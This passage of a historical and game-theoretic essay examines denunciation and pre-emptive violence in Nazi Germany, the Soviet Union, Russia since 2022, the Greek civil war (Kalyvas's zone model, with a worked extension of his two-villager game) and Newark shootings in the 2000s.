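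Studies of particular offences have produced much higher figures. Mallmann cites research on Lower Franconia, the Saarland, Krefeld and Schleswig-Holstein, where private denunciations led to 55 to 80 per cent of charges for critical remarks about the regime (prosecuted under a "treachery" law), sexual relations between Jews and "Aryans", forbidden contact with foreigners, and listening to foreign radio. The historian Robert Gellately, who did the research on Lower Franconia, also sampled files from three regions on friendly relations between Germans and Polish labourers. According to a summary of his data that the University of Oregon has put online, voluntary denunciation was the largest single source of information in almost all the samples, and the Gestapo discovered none of the cases by its own observation.

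The two sets of figures are compatible. Mann counted every kind of case, including organised resistance, which outsiders rarely saw. To break up resistance groups, the Gestapo recruited informers inside them, often members it had arrested. The higher percentages are for cases about things people did at home, at work or in the pub, where a neighbour or colleague might notice. Ordinary Germans could get the secret police to act against someone, but mainly against people they knew, for things only acquaintances would have seen.

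### Quarrels on the staircase

Mann could establish a motive for 130 of the 213 reports. In 50, the accuser seems to have acted out of loyalty to the regime. The other 80 came from private conflicts. They made up more than a third of all the reports and about three-fifths of those with a known motive. Of these 80, 28 were disputes between residents of the same building, 15 were within families, and 18 concerned work, business rivalry or money.

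According to Mann, most of the private reports were knowingly false, though he gives no percentage. In July 1935 an anonymous caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers found it in the man's sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller was the wife's lover, who had written the leaflet and planted it during a visit to get rid of the husband. He hadn't expected them to arrest her too. His conscience troubled him, and the next day he rang again to say the leaflet had been planted.

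Other accusers told the truth, and the results were worse. A judge in Frankfurt had befriended two Jewish girls, and his jealous wife urged the Gestapo to send them east so that he could no longer meet them. No office, including the Gestapo, had the girls on record as Jews until someone reported them. According to the head of the Gestapo's Jewish section in Frankfurt, whom Mallmann quotes, they were deported on the next transport. The girls had done nothing to the wife, so this was a predatory strike, and she ran almost no risk because they had no authority to complain to.

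Mallmann, too, concludes that most denouncers were pursuing private conflicts. *Individual oppositional behavior*, from the Documentation Centre of Austrian Resistance (DÖW), lists the motives of denouncers in Vienna as envy, viciousness, a craving for recognition, private quarrels and a sense of civic duty, but does not list fear.

One of the five cases Mann describes in detail may have been a pre-emptive strike. Around the turn of 1940, a lathe operator at an arms factory sided with his sister-in-law in a dispute with her quarrelsome neighbour. He told the neighbour off and threatened to report him to the local branch of the Nazi Party. The neighbour, a court guard, then wrote to the Gestapo that the lathe operator had been posing as a party official. The threat had made a report against the guard much more likely, and by writing first he could hope to make any later complaint look like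 revenge. But he may simply have been angry at being told off. The Gestapo could not establish what had happened. It closed the case and told the guard that household quarrels were a matter for the local arbitrator.

Mann's figures may include other accusers who acted out of fear. He had no category for people who denounced someone because they expected that person to denounce them, and he would probably have counted such cases as private conflicts.

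Only seven of the 213 reports were anonymous. Accusers made 110 in person and 71 in writing. The Gestapo did not necessarily tell the accused who had reported him, but he could usually guess if he had quarrelled with someone in his building. Most people who went ahead with a report were apparently not much worried about retaliation.

Women made only about 16 per cent of reports under the treachery law in Krefeld, 19 per cent in Lower Franconia and 25 per cent in the Palatinate, according to the historian Bernward Dörner's *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation* (2001). They might have used denunciation more than men did if it had mainly given power to Hobbes's weakest, the people with no other means of hurting anyone. Dörner suggests that some women may have left the reporting to their husbands.

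### Why historians disagree

In the 1990s Gellately, Mallmann and others described Nazi Germany as a society that largely policed itself. Their account replaced the view, held by most historians for decades after the war, that the Gestapo was an all-seeing force that held down a frightened population. Gellately's *Denunciation as a subject of historical research* (2001) argues that authoritarian regimes need more public involvement in surveillance than other states do, because they want to control more of people's lives.

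Dörner thinks the correction went too far. Police files contain only the remarks that somebody reported, so historians who rely on them can easily overestimate how common informing was. In 1937 the Gestapo registered 17,168 reports under the treachery law nationwide, or about one for every 4,000 inhabitants. He estimates that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks went unreported, so most people who heard one kept quiet. Some agreed with the remark, while others didn't want to ruin the speaker's family or expected their own neighbours to shun them for informing. Others feared revenge from the accused and his relatives and friends, including accusations in return.

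Dörner's other objection concerns the state's role. People had reason to report grumbling about the government only after the Nazis made it a crime, within weeks of taking power. The offices and party branches they opened everywhere also accepted reports, which shortened informers' journeys and, he writes, lowered their inhibitions. The Gestapo then decided whether a report came to nothing or sent someone to a concentration camp. The historian Eric Johnson, who worked on the Krefeld files, likewise objected to shifting responsibility from Gestapo officers to ordinary Germans.

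Much of this dispute is about what to count. The public started a large share of certain kinds of case, but only a small share of the people who could have started one did. In *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, Gellately (1997) accepts that the findings call for new thinking about what "willingness" and "consent" mean in a dictatorship. Historians also disagree about blame, and better counting won't settle that disagreement.

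Dörner's figures suggest that the average German had little reason to strike first. With a yearly risk of about one in 4,000, nobody could justify denouncing a peaceful neighbour as a precaution, even if doing so was easy. The risk was higher for people in the middle of a feud, and for communists and committed Catholics, who appear in the treachery files more often than their numbers would predict. But Dörner argues that there were enough informers for people to assume any group might include one, and that this kept the whole population on edge. People responded mainly by watching what they said. Silence protected them without hurting anyone, and it must have been easier to bear than going to the Gestapo to denounce someone.

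### A regime annoyed by its own informers

The Nazi leaders wanted denunciations but disliked many of those they received. In April 1934 Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, declared that every German had the right to report matters to the Führer or the party without having to answer for it. Within months the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the regional governments to stamp out denunciation as unworthy of the German people. According to Mallmann, the daily press in Giessen alone published 17 articles against informers.

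In September 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, called for a "people's reporting service" but also ordered his officers to act against anyone who made unjustified or exaggerated reports for personal reasons. They were to give such people a stern warning and send malicious ones to a concentration camp. The plan for the reporting service included penalties for Germans who failed to report what they knew, but the regime dropped the plan because it feared damaging national solidarity. Germans therefore never faced the kind of threat that had driven conversos to inform, and in Bergemann's terms they were volunteers.

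The threat against false accusers doesn't seem to have deterred many. In Mann's sample, reports from the public rose from 1939 and peaked in 1941. The war had created new crimes to report, so the number might have been even higher without the threat. But in February 1941 Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had to tell his offices to examine motives closely when husbands and wives reported each other, in case an innocent person was jailed because their spouse wanted grounds for divorce.

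False accusers could not predict whether they would be punished. The lover who planted the leaflet got two and a half years in prison. The director of a metals research institute, who accused an engineer of betraying secrets during a patent dispute between them in 1941, apparently suffered nothing. The Gestapo filled two volumes with the case, cleared the engineer and wrote to him that it had informed various gentlemen of his innocence. Even when a court might punish a false accuser, it needed time to establish that he had lied, and by then he had often done some of the harm he intended. The Gestapo held a quarter of the people denounced for personal reasons, for three days on average, before officers realized the accusations were baseless.

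Careful officers could at least limit the damage. *"Polenfreundlichkeit" and Pettiness* (Weyland, 2024) examines dozens of wartime files from the Ruhr, where people accused neighbours of Polish descent of being loyal to Poland. Gestapo officers were surprisingly discerning and often put the accusation down to a personal vendetta, though many residents seem to have guessed that it would interest them. Mann found angry notes in the Düsseldorf files from officers who had spent days on reports of this kind. The Gestapo could have deterred these accusers by punishing them consistently, but Mallmann thinks it tolerated private denunciations because they improved its detection rate and made it seem to be everywhere.

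### Fear in the Soviet Union

Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, calls fear the most important reason for denunciation in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and 1930s. From 1927 the criminal code made it an offence not to report counter-revolutionary crimes, so people could go to prison for keeping quiet. Almost everyone also had something to hide on the forms that employers and officials required, such as a middle-class father, an arrested relative or friends abroad, and anyone who knew the secret could expose them. People tried to prove their own loyalty by denouncing neighbours, colleagues and relatives as disloyal.

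The danger was greatest in the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. By Scherbakova's figures, the authorities arrested some 1.6 million people in about a year and sentenced more than 650,000 of them to be shot. In 1937 the poet Selvinsky told a meeting of the Writers' Union that he had once gone to see Trotsky, and that Bukharin might have led him astray. The regime by then regarded both men as arch-enemies. Selvinsky added that he was happy to have exposed the spies by testifying to the NKVD, the secret police. He confessed the dangerous part of his past before anyone else could bring it up, and offered other people's names as proof that he had changed.

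Wendy Goldman's *Inventing the Enemy* (2011), a history of the terror in five Moscow factories, shows how this worked among ordinary employees and party members. Suppose the police arrest an engineer. At the next party meeting, his colleagues will want to know who recommended him, who drank with him and why nobody noticed that he was an enemy. A foreman who was close to him can wait for the questions, or he can speak first and say that he has long doubted both the engineer and the head of the workshop, who protected him. Speaking first makes the foreman look vigilant, but if the head of the workshop speaks before him, anything the foreman says afterwards will sound like an excuse. Goldman found people protecting themselves by naming names, shifting blame and denouncing others pre-emptively. This helped the terror spread, because each person who made himself safer this way put someone else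 in danger.

This is a security dilemma among ordinary people, and the factories Goldman studied are the clearest evidence of one in either dictatorship. But much of what people feared was the party and the NKVD, and someone who needed to look vigilant could name anyone, whether or not that person threatened them. As in the Inquisition's grace period, the authorities had made silence dangerous. The workshop head in the example threatened the foreman only because officials were demanding to know who had failed to spot an enemy; otherwise, both men could have kept quiet.

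Denouncing someone also gave little protection. Interrogators beat names out of prisoners, so an arrested man could still name the colleague who had reported him. In 1937 the police arrested many denouncers, both volunteers and people they had forced to inform. Scherbakova found from memoirs that most people were terrified when the NKVD tried to recruit them, because any contact with it seemed to increase their own risk of arrest. In terms of the threshold model, striking first did not reduce the harm by much. A calm person might have preferred to stay out of sight, but party meetings did not allow it.

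There is no Soviet equivalent of Mann's count. Scherbakova considers it extremely difficult to say what share of denunciations came from envy, revenge or ill will and what share from fear or belief. Believers were certainly common, especially in the party, and some reported their own husbands, wives or children to it. They usually did so openly, in meetings or in the press. Greed also played a part. Housing was so short that some people denounced a neighbour in the hope of getting his room. They generally did not get it. Of the 7,517 rooms that the authorities confiscated in Moscow between August 1937 and February 1938, 4,327 went to the NKVD.

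Historians also disagree about the number of voluntary denunciations. In *Supplicants and Citizens*, a mid-1990s article based on newly opened archives, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick studied Soviet citizens' letters to the authorities in the 1930s and found that denunciations peaked in 1937 and 1938. Scherbakova, however, writes that voluntary denunciations were relatively few in 1937 and much more common around 1950. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, wanted to show Stalin that the whole people was helping to destroy its enemies, so he ordered regular reports on how many enemies citizens had helped to catch. The figures were so small compared with total arrests that he soon stopped asking for them. Both historians can be right if people wrote a great many letters but the NKVD found most of its victims in other ways.

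If so, the Soviet terror is weaker evidence about denunciation than its reputation suggests. Fear of being denounced was widespread and led some people to denounce others first, but most of the arrests would have happened without denunciations.

Victims could rarely retaliate against an informer, except in the Soviet labour camps, where prisoners murdered many informers in the late 1940s. A report made in the camps could immediately put a fellow prisoner in a punishment cell or lengthen his sentence. Former prisoners remembered camp informers with far more hatred than they did the people whose reports had sent them to the camps.

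### The party turns on its slanderers

In January 1938 the party's Central Committee passed a resolution against the mass expulsion of party members. It blamed careerists who hoped to win promotion by having others expelled, and members who attacked their comrades indiscriminately to protect themselves from being accused of insufficient vigilance. The Soviet leadership had identified defensive denunciation as a motive within its own party. It was not neutral, however, because blaming members drew attention away from its own role in frightening them.

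Local committees reviewed appeals and readmitted many of the members they had expelled, and the authorities prosecuted some accusers for slander. This made false accusation riskier inside the party, but it did not stop the terror. At the end of the same month the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, authorised the NKVD to arrest another 57,200 people under its programme of mass arrests, and to shoot 48,000 of them. The mass arrests continued until November. The police were filling quotas, largely from lists of suspects and from interrogations, and did not need letters from the public.

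After the terror ended, the regime used slanderers as scapegoats. Speakers at the 1939 party congress spoke at length about false denunciations and cited one man who had supposedly written 112. Scherbakova explains that when officials said someone had been "arrested on a false denunciation", interrogators had usually beaten his name out of another prisoner. Many victims also accepted the official explanation, because it was easier to blame a wicked individual than the whole system.

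### Russia since 2022

Mass denunciation returned to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. New laws made it a crime to spread "false" statements about the army, which gave people something to report. Oxana Schmies, an analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the state media regulator received about 300,000 denunciations in 2022. Some of these may concern a website or a broadcast, so the figure is not a count of people accused. Her article is an opinion piece that blames the revival on Russia's failure to face its Soviet past and does not try to measure motives.

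In the cases she describes, the accuser often had no visible quarrel with the target. A pensioner reported the St Petersburg artist Sasha Skochilenko for replacing supermarket price tags with anti-war messages. A court sentenced Skochilenko to seven years in prison in 2023, and she left Russia in a prisoner exchange the following year. The Russian news site Mediazona identified a woman in her thirties who has made more than 900 complaints, some against Russian soldiers who surrendered. The woman has money of her own and said she learned the practice as a child by helping her grandfather, a retired army officer.

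Fear could have played a part when 12-year-old Masha Moskaleva's teacher reported her for drawing an anti-war picture in class. The authorities took her from her father and put her into care. The teacher may have supported the war, but other children had probably seen the drawing, and a teacher who ignored it would have had to worry about what they told their parents.

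## Denunciation and retaliation in the Greek civil war

Greek villagers in 1943 and 1944 could denounce someone to either of two rival authorities, while German and Soviet denouncers had only one state to report to. In Germany and the Soviet Union, a victim's family who wanted revenge had to ask the same police who had arrested him. The German army occupied Greece with the help of Greek collaborators, including armed units called the Security Battalions. EAM, a resistance movement led by the Communists, had its own guerrillas and committees across much of the countryside. Each side killed people for helping the other and relied on villagers to identify them, so anyone could try to get an enemy killed by telling one side that he worked for the other.

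Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, predicted that the villages where the two sides were equally strong would be the least violent, because everyone there had reason to fear revenge. The logic of the security dilemma suggests the opposite, that fear would make people in these villages strike first. An accusation took only a few words and could get its target killed, and where both sides came and went, two enemies each knew that the other could make one.

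### Five zones of control

*A Theory of Irregular War I*, the book's fourth chapter, deals with wars without a front line, where fighters and spies live among civilians and look like them. Armies in such wars can rarely find their enemies without help. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. The people who can identify a fighter or a spy are usually his neighbours.

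An army can punish whole villages without the villagers' help, but then obedience no longer keeps anyone safe, and people look to the other side for protection. *Selective violence*, Kalyvas's term for punishing particular people for what they have supposedly done, works better, but the army needs names, and villagers decide whether to supply them.

He divides territory into five zones according to who controls it. The "incumbents" are the existing authorities, who in Greece were the occupiers and the Greeks working with them.

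| Zone | Who controls it | What Kalyvas expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incumbents, completely | No killing by incumbents |
| 2 | Mostly incumbents | Denunciations to incumbents, who kill selectively |
| 3 | Both sides equally | No denunciations and no selective killing |
| 4 | Mostly insurgents | Denunciations to insurgents, who kill selectively |
| 5 | Insurgents, completely | No killing by insurgents |

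In his research on Greece, Kalyvas assigned a village to zone 3 if the incumbents had troops stationed there who did not move freely at night, their officials usually slept away from home, and guerrillas regularly visited after dark.

He expects zones 1 and 3 to be peaceful for different reasons. In zone 1 a villager could denounce a personal enemy quite safely, because that person's friends have nobody to complain to. But the authorities know that hardly anyone there helps the insurgents, so they assume that most accusations are false and ignore them, and after a few failures people stop making them. The authorities' refusal to act protects people in zone 1, and an AI service that complied with every request would remove that protection. In zone 3 many people do help the enemy, often while helping both sides, and the armies badly want names. People refuse to give them because they fear retaliation.

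### Revenge through the other side

The family of a murdered man could try to kill whoever had denounced him, but Kalyvas thinks that most people cannot bring themselves to kill. In a civil war, they can instead denounce the denouncer to the rival army and let its men do the killing. This counter-denunciation makes revenge much easier for ordinary people, just as denunciation made the original attack easier. Kalyvas writes that civil war offers "irresistible opportunities to many people who are not naturally bloodthirsty". His account suggests that people will have others carry out a killing that they would never carry out themselves, which is relevant to how much easier an AI service could make an attack.

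Families can retaliate in this way only if they know whom to blame and can reach an army able to act. In small communities they usually know who is to blame. Kalyvas describes a Greek village where a hooded informer came with the Germans to point out members of the resistance. So many people in the square recognised him that he had to take the hood off. People who pass on military secrets are harder to identify, but when a denunciation grows out of a private quarrel, the quarrel makes the informer easy to identify.

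Whether people can turn to an army depends on who controls the area. Kalyvas's Greek article *Μορφές, Διαστάσεις και Πρακτικές της Βίας στον Eμφύλιο (1943-1949)* ("Forms, Dimensions and Practices of Violence in the Civil War"), posted on his website in 2017, quotes a description of the town of Argos in June 1944, where people who had lost relatives or property to the guerrillas went straight to the Gestapo. One man reported that the guerrillas had taken his relatives that night, another that they had burned down his house, and a third that they had wiped out his family.

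The prospect of retaliation could restrain even people with strong motives. One villager told Kalyvas that he had not denounced the leftists who caused his uncle's death because "there were partisans roaming around the village" and "you did not know what could happen to you". In another case, a visiting guerrilla had a local man tried by a makeshift court and beat the man up. This angered a Communist villager, who complained, "You are leaving but we have to stay here."

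Whole communities could make the same calculation. In June 1944 the Germans arrested several men in the small town of Ermioni and accused them of belonging to EAM, which had run the town since the year before. An assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether to hand over fifteen local people and, to everyone's surprise, voted by secret ballot to deport more than half of them. A smaller committee asked for advice in nearby Kranidi, where the Germans had just shot six men handed over in a similar way, and was told to free all the prisoners. When the guerrillas returned to Ermioni, the townspeople asked the former prisoners to speak up for them and prevent reprisals. The secret ballot suggests how differently people may act when nobody can trace a decision back to them.

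### The two-villager game

Kalyvas puts this reasoning into a simple game. Two villagers, A and B, are enemies, and each supports a different army. Each decides whether to denounce the other to his own side. The value to A of B's death is *x*, and the cost to A of his own death is *y*, which is larger. The army acts on A's report and succeeds in killing B with probability *p*. If it does, there is a probability *q* that B's family has A killed in return. Denouncing B is therefore worth

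p(x − qy)

to A, and B faces the same calculation. Each man has his own q, which falls as his side's control of the village grows, because a strong army can protect its informers.

If x/y is greater than both men's values of q, both denounce. If it is less than both, neither does. If it lies between them, only the man whose side is stronger denounces. In Kalyvas's simulation, x is 33 and y is 100, so a villager denounces when q, the chance of retaliation, is below 0.33. In a village that his own side mostly controls, q might be 0.1, and denouncing would be worth 23 if the killing was certain to succeed. In an evenly divided village, where q is 0.5, it would be worth −17. Kalyvas compares the resulting peace to the "mutually assured destruction" of the nuclear powers. The victim's family can retaliate after he is killed, as missile submarines could have after a first strike in the Cold War.

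If both values of q are low, both men denounce, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each man does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so the attacks are predatory.

Kalyvas thinks this outcome very unlikely in a civil war, because it requires two armies each strong enough to protect their informers in the same place. But secrecy could produce it without any army, because q would be low for everybody if families could not find out who had made a report. The game assumes that they always can.

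### Adding the fear of being denounced

Kalyvas says that his predictions are "at odds with the logic of the security dilemma". But the game as he wrote it could not have produced pre-emption in any zone, because a denunciation by B does A the same damage whether or not A has denounced B. A's gain from denouncing B is p(x − qy) whether or not B is about to denounce him, so the threat gives him no added reason to strike first. In the terms of the earlier model, the game sets the first-strike advantage at zero.

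That assumption is strange when the strike is meant to kill, because B cannot denounce A to the Germans once the guerrillas have shot him. A more realistic game would also include *b*, the chance, in A's view, that B is going to denounce A, and *d*, the chance that denouncing B first would stop B.

Take Kalyvas's values again, with q at 0.5 for both men and killing certain to follow a denunciation. Denouncing B still costs A 17 on balance, because the risk of retaliation outweighs the satisfaction of being rid of him. Being denounced costs A 83.5, which is the 100 for his own life less 16.5 for the even chance that his family avenges him. By going first, A escapes this loss with probability b × d. So denouncing pays when

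b × d × 83.5 > 17

or when b × d is greater than about 0.20. If A has an even chance of stopping B, he should denounce him once he thinks it more than about 41 per cent likely that B will denounce him. Below that level he should keep quiet. The players are now in an assurance game.

The amount of fear required rises steeply with the chance of retaliation:

| Chance of retaliation (q) | b × d must be greater than |
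|---|---|
| 0.33 or less | 0 (he denounces without any fear) |
| 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 (he never denounces) |

If retaliation is certain, a man gains nothing by denouncing his enemy first, even if he is sure that his enemy is about to denounce him and that he can prevent it, because both men die either way. Kalyvas's conclusion therefore still holds with this change if families nearly always retaliate, but not if they retaliate only half the time.

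The original game also counts a man's death twice if his enemy denounces him and his enemy's family takes revenge. If we count each death once, A has a reason to denounce B even when this cannot stop B from denouncing him. With q at 0.5, if A is certain to be denounced, he loses 83.5 by staying silent and 67 by denouncing B, because he then makes sure that B dies too. Retaliation does not deter him, since he expects to die anyway. He should denounce B once he puts the chance of being denounced above about 51 per cent. Counting each death once lowers the amount of fear needed for A to denounce B whenever d is less than 1, unless retaliation is certain.

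The villagers' behaviour in zone 3 is therefore much better evidence than the game. They certainly had something to fear. Kalyvas stresses that people in civil wars often fear not only soldiers but also being denounced by their own neighbours. If the villagers still kept quiet, then either retaliation was very likely or denouncing an enemy was a poor way to stop him from denouncing them.

The second explanation is plausible for Greece. A denouncer typically went to a member of a local committee, which discussed the case and could pass it on, drop it or veto any violence. That gave the target time to hear about the denunciation and respond. One committee member told Kalyvas about a young man who denounced the brother of a girl he loved because the brother had interfered, and said he ignored the denunciation. If such delays and refusals kept d below 0.20, then with q at 0.5 pre-emption would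 not have been worthwhile at any level of fear, at least under Kalyvas's way of adding up the payoffs.

### The killings in the Argolid

Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. More than 90 per cent of the region's civil war victims died in 1943 and 1944. He spent ten months there, conducted about 200 interviews with people from all sides, and used court archives and unpublished memoirs. According to provisional figures in his Greek article, the left killed 368 people in 58 villages between the autumn of 1943 and the autumn of 1944, and the occupiers and their collaborators killed 306. In the two districts he studied, almost 2 per cent of the rural civilian population died within a year.

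| Terrain | Killed by the left | Killed by occupiers and collaborators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Edge of the plain | 37 | 61 | 98 |
| Eastern hills | 131 | 165 | 296 |
| Western hills | 127 | 28 | 155 |
| Mountains | 65 | 38 | 103 |

Two-thirds of the victims died in the hills, between the plain and the mountains where the guerrillas were based. This does not show which explanation is right, because Kalyvas expects most selective killings in zones 2 and 4, the security dilemma implies that most would occur in zone 3, and all three zones could lie in the hills. The totals also include people whom German troops killed in reprisals or rural sweeps without anyone having denounced them. During some sweeps, the Germans announced that they would shoot anyone they caught outside the village, while the guerrillas threatened to execute anyone who stayed.

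A proper test has to compare villages by their level of control and separate selective killings from the rest. The book's ninth chapter, *Empirics II*, does this and finds the results "broadly supportive of the theory". Some villages, however, escaped violence even though denouncing someone would have been safe. Kalyvas attributes this to people who had protected each other at a dangerous moment and felt bound to keep doing so. Other villages had more killing than the theory predicted, which he attributes to a desire for revenge strong enough to override caution. Even then, people mostly took revenge when retaliation was unlikely.

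The book's *Introduction* describes two neighbouring villages, Manesi and Gerbesi, whose different fates illustrate how much local solidarity could matter. The villages had similar farms, the same conservative outlook and many family names in common. In August 1944 guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, including old people and small children, and neighbours and even relatives of the victims helped to plan it. The same guerrillas went to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers thwarted them.

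These findings count against the idea that people strike first whenever they and an enemy both have a deadly weapon. But Kalyvas counted killings, not denunciations. Several people told him about their own part in violence, but he found no one in Greece who openly admitted to denouncing anyone. A village with little violence might have had no denunciations, or a committee that suppressed them. His theory also does not depend on people's motives for denouncing, so killings in zone 2 would confirm it whether fear or spite led to them.

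The theory also assumes that villagers judge the risk of retaliation well and expect control to stay as it is. Kalyvas concedes that people are often poor judges of risk. When he asked Greeks why anyone would denounce a neighbour if there was even a small chance of retaliation, they pointed to how the locals drove. He defends the assumption about control by arguing that people in a civil war seldom look beyond the next few weeks. If so, deterrence depends on whether an enemy's family can reach the other army now, and the prospect that this army might return in a year does much less to restrain anyone.

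### Tests in other wars

*Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reviews later studies that looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The best support came from American military records of the Vietnam War, which Kalyvas had analysed with Matthew Kocher. The Vietcong, the Communist guerrillas, killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets they controlled completely, the two sides contested equally, or the government held.

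Other studies found selective violence where the theory predicts little. Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city where right-wing paramilitaries drove out left-wing rebels. The paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the rebels largely controlled, and the rebels killed selectively in areas where the two sides were close to equal. Ravi Bhavnani and two colleagues found that Israel used more selective violence in areas largely controlled by Palestinian factions than in areas it mostly controlled, and that there was a moderate amount in mixed areas.

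Neither result shows that neighbours were striking first. According to Vargas, the paramilitaries got their information mainly from rebels who had changed sides, and Bhavnani and his colleagues attribute the Israeli pattern to the quality of Israel's information and its much greater power. An army that can get names from prisoners or defectors does not need villagers to risk their lives by talking. The findings do limit the theory, however, because fear of retaliation protects people in a divided place only if the armed group has no other way to identify its targets.

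Rex Douglass reexamined the Vietnam War and found something closer to the Inquisition's Edict of Grace. The South Vietnamese government's selective violence was concentrated in areas that were contested or partly under rebel control, where villagers should have been too afraid of the rebels to inform. Douglass argued that the government's threat of indiscriminate bombing and shelling persuaded them to inform anyway. Communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence.

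Kalyvas treats these findings as reasons to extend his model. He proposes dropping the assumptions that information comes mainly from local civilians, that armed groups use violence only to stop people helping the enemy, that each local conflict has just two sides, and that rival groups behave alike. Each change is reasonable, but a model with all four could fit almost any pattern of killing. The original model's prediction was easier to prove wrong, which makes its success in the Argolid and in the Vietcong data more impressive.

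The Spanish civil war of 1936 to 1939 shows what can happen to evenly divided communities when retaliation is not possible. The war had front lines, so most places were firmly controlled by one side or the other, and a victim's family had no rival army to turn to. Laia Balcells found that the first round of killings behind the lines was worst where left and right had been almost level in prewar elections. Later rounds were worst in the places that had suffered most in the first, which suggests revenge. Her data do not show how many of the early killers feared their victims and how many simply wanted to be rid of political rivals.

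## Shootings in Newark: killing to avoid being killed

Newark, New Jersey, had 58 murders in 2000 and 105 in 2006. At the national murder rate, a city of that size would have had 16. Newark had no civil war and no authority inviting denunciations, but people with enemies could get guns, and the police were making fewer and fewer arrests for murder. *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones* (O'Flaherty and Sethi, 2010) argues that many of the killers shot because they were afraid of being shot.

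People rarely rob someone to avoid being robbed. A robber gains money whatever his victim was planning, and robbing someone who might rob him does not make him safer. But most people would gain little from killing someone, even if no law punished it, unless that person was about to kill them. Grace Doyle, who shot her husband in Chicago in 1899, said that otherwise he "would have killed me tomorrow".

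### Two enemies and two weapons

In O'Flaherty and Sethi's model, two people are in a dispute. Each can go unarmed, use a weak weapon, or use a deadly one, which takes more money or effort. "Weapon" includes skill and effort, so the weak option might be firing from a speeding car and the deadly one walking up to the target and shooting. In their main example, the weak option kills an unarmed target with probability 0.2 and the deadly one with probability 0.6. If both people are armed, chance decides who shoots first. If the first shot fails to kill, the other person shoots back once and the dispute ends.

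Carrying a weapon makes a person safer only because a dead enemy cannot shoot back. An unarmed person facing an enemy with the deadly weapon dies with probability 0.60. If the person has the deadly weapon too, he may shoot first, and his probability of dying falls to 0.42.

Let *D* be the danger, meaning the chance that an unarmed person dies in a dispute with a typical opponent. Let *V* be the cost of being killed, and *k* the cost to the shooter of having killed someone, which includes punishment and guilt, less any gain or satisfaction. A person arms himself and shoots when

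k < DV / (2 − D)

If there is no danger, only predators, the people with a negative k, shoot. With V at 20, everyone with a k below about 2 shoots when the danger is 0.18. A danger of 0.60 raises that limit to 8.6.

People differ in k, and nobody knows anyone else's. In the example, k follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When its average is 1.03, the city can settle at a danger of 0.18 or 0.60. Both levels are equilibria, meaning that if people expect one of them, their reactions produce it. When the average drops to 1.02, the lower equilibrium disappears. The model's formulas give the killings in the last column.

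| | Danger | Disputes that end in a killing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts out of fear | 0.03 | 6% |
| Lower equilibrium, average k of 1.03 | 0.18 | 33% |
| Only equilibrium, average k of 1.02 | 0.60 | 84% |

Even the lower equilibrium is far more violent than any real city, so the example shows that a jump is possible but not how large a real one would be. Raising the average k back to 1.03 would not undo the jump, because people would still expect a danger of 0.60 and arm themselves accordingly. By the same formulas, the average would have to rise to about 3 before the violent equilibrium disappeared. In reality, people would also still have the guns they had bought and the aim they had practised.

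Lighter punishment could set off the jump, and so could cheaper or deadlier weapons or a greater fear of being killed.

O'Flaherty and Sethi think most American communities are "peaceable kingdoms", where so few people are close to shooting that researchers can safely ignore pre-emption. In "war zones", many are, and fear multiplies the effect of any change.

### Deadlier shootings

The model predicts that as pre-emptive killing spreads in a city, murders will rise much faster than shootings, because people switch to deadlier methods and feuds end sooner when fewer victims survive to shoot back. Newark's police logs broadly fit this prediction. Between 2000 and 2006, shootings rose by 14 per cent, from about 600 to 690, while gun murders rose from 41 to 91. Of the shootings that hit someone, 14 per cent were fatal in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2006.

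O'Flaherty and Sethi write that shootings "did not rise appreciably", but this depends on the years they compare. They attribute 77 per cent of the rise in gun murders between 2000 and 2007, when shootings fell, to hits becoming deadlier. If the comparison ends in 2006, that share is 56 per cent by their figures. Shootings were also unusually frequent in 2000. Compared with the average for 1999 to 2003, Newark had about 42 extra gun murders in 2006, and more frequent shooting accounts for 18 to 22 of them.

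Autopsy reports showed that gunshot victims had become more likely to die because shooters were aiming better or getting closer, using larger calibres and firing more shots. A single cheap new gun should have changed only one or two of these, so the variety suggests that people were trying harder to kill.

However, people may try harder to kill for reasons other than fear. In the model, even people who feel no fear choose the deadlier weapon more often when killing has milder consequences for them.

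### Fear or weaker policing

Several other explanations fit the facts poorly. Popular culture and the national gun market are unlikely causes, because the national murder rate was flat, and among the big cities that O'Flaherty and Sethi compared with Newark, murders fell in eleven and rose faster than in Newark in only four. The share of New Jersey suicides committed with guns did not rise, which suggests that guns had not become easier to get. Surveys and hospital records showed no growth in drug use, at least in the first half of the period. Unemployment was nearly the same in 2006 as in 2000. Worse emergency care would have killed more people in every group, but 43 of the 47 additional victims were Black men.

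Pre-emption could explain this concentration, because people fear and kill their own acquaintances and rivals. *Homicide in black and white* applies the same reasoning to the whole country, where Black Americans are six times as likely as white Americans to be murdered. The paper argues that disputes escalate where people expect others to be dangerous, and that this expectation is self-fulfilling.

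The criminal justice system had clearly weakened. In Essex County, which includes Newark, police made 0.60 arrests per murder in 2000 and 0.42 in 2006, while the ratio in the rest of New Jersey barely changed. This ratio only roughly indicates the share of murders that police solve, because they sometimes arrest several people for one murder. The number of state prisoners from the county fell by 15 per cent between 2001 and 2006, and Newark lost 8 per cent of its police officers. The first version of the study, *Peaceable kingdoms and war zones* (2007), listed a "probably" falling conviction rate among the causes. In the published version, the two economists say they do not know whether the rate rose or fell, although the county prosecutor's office had a terrible reputation in murder cases.

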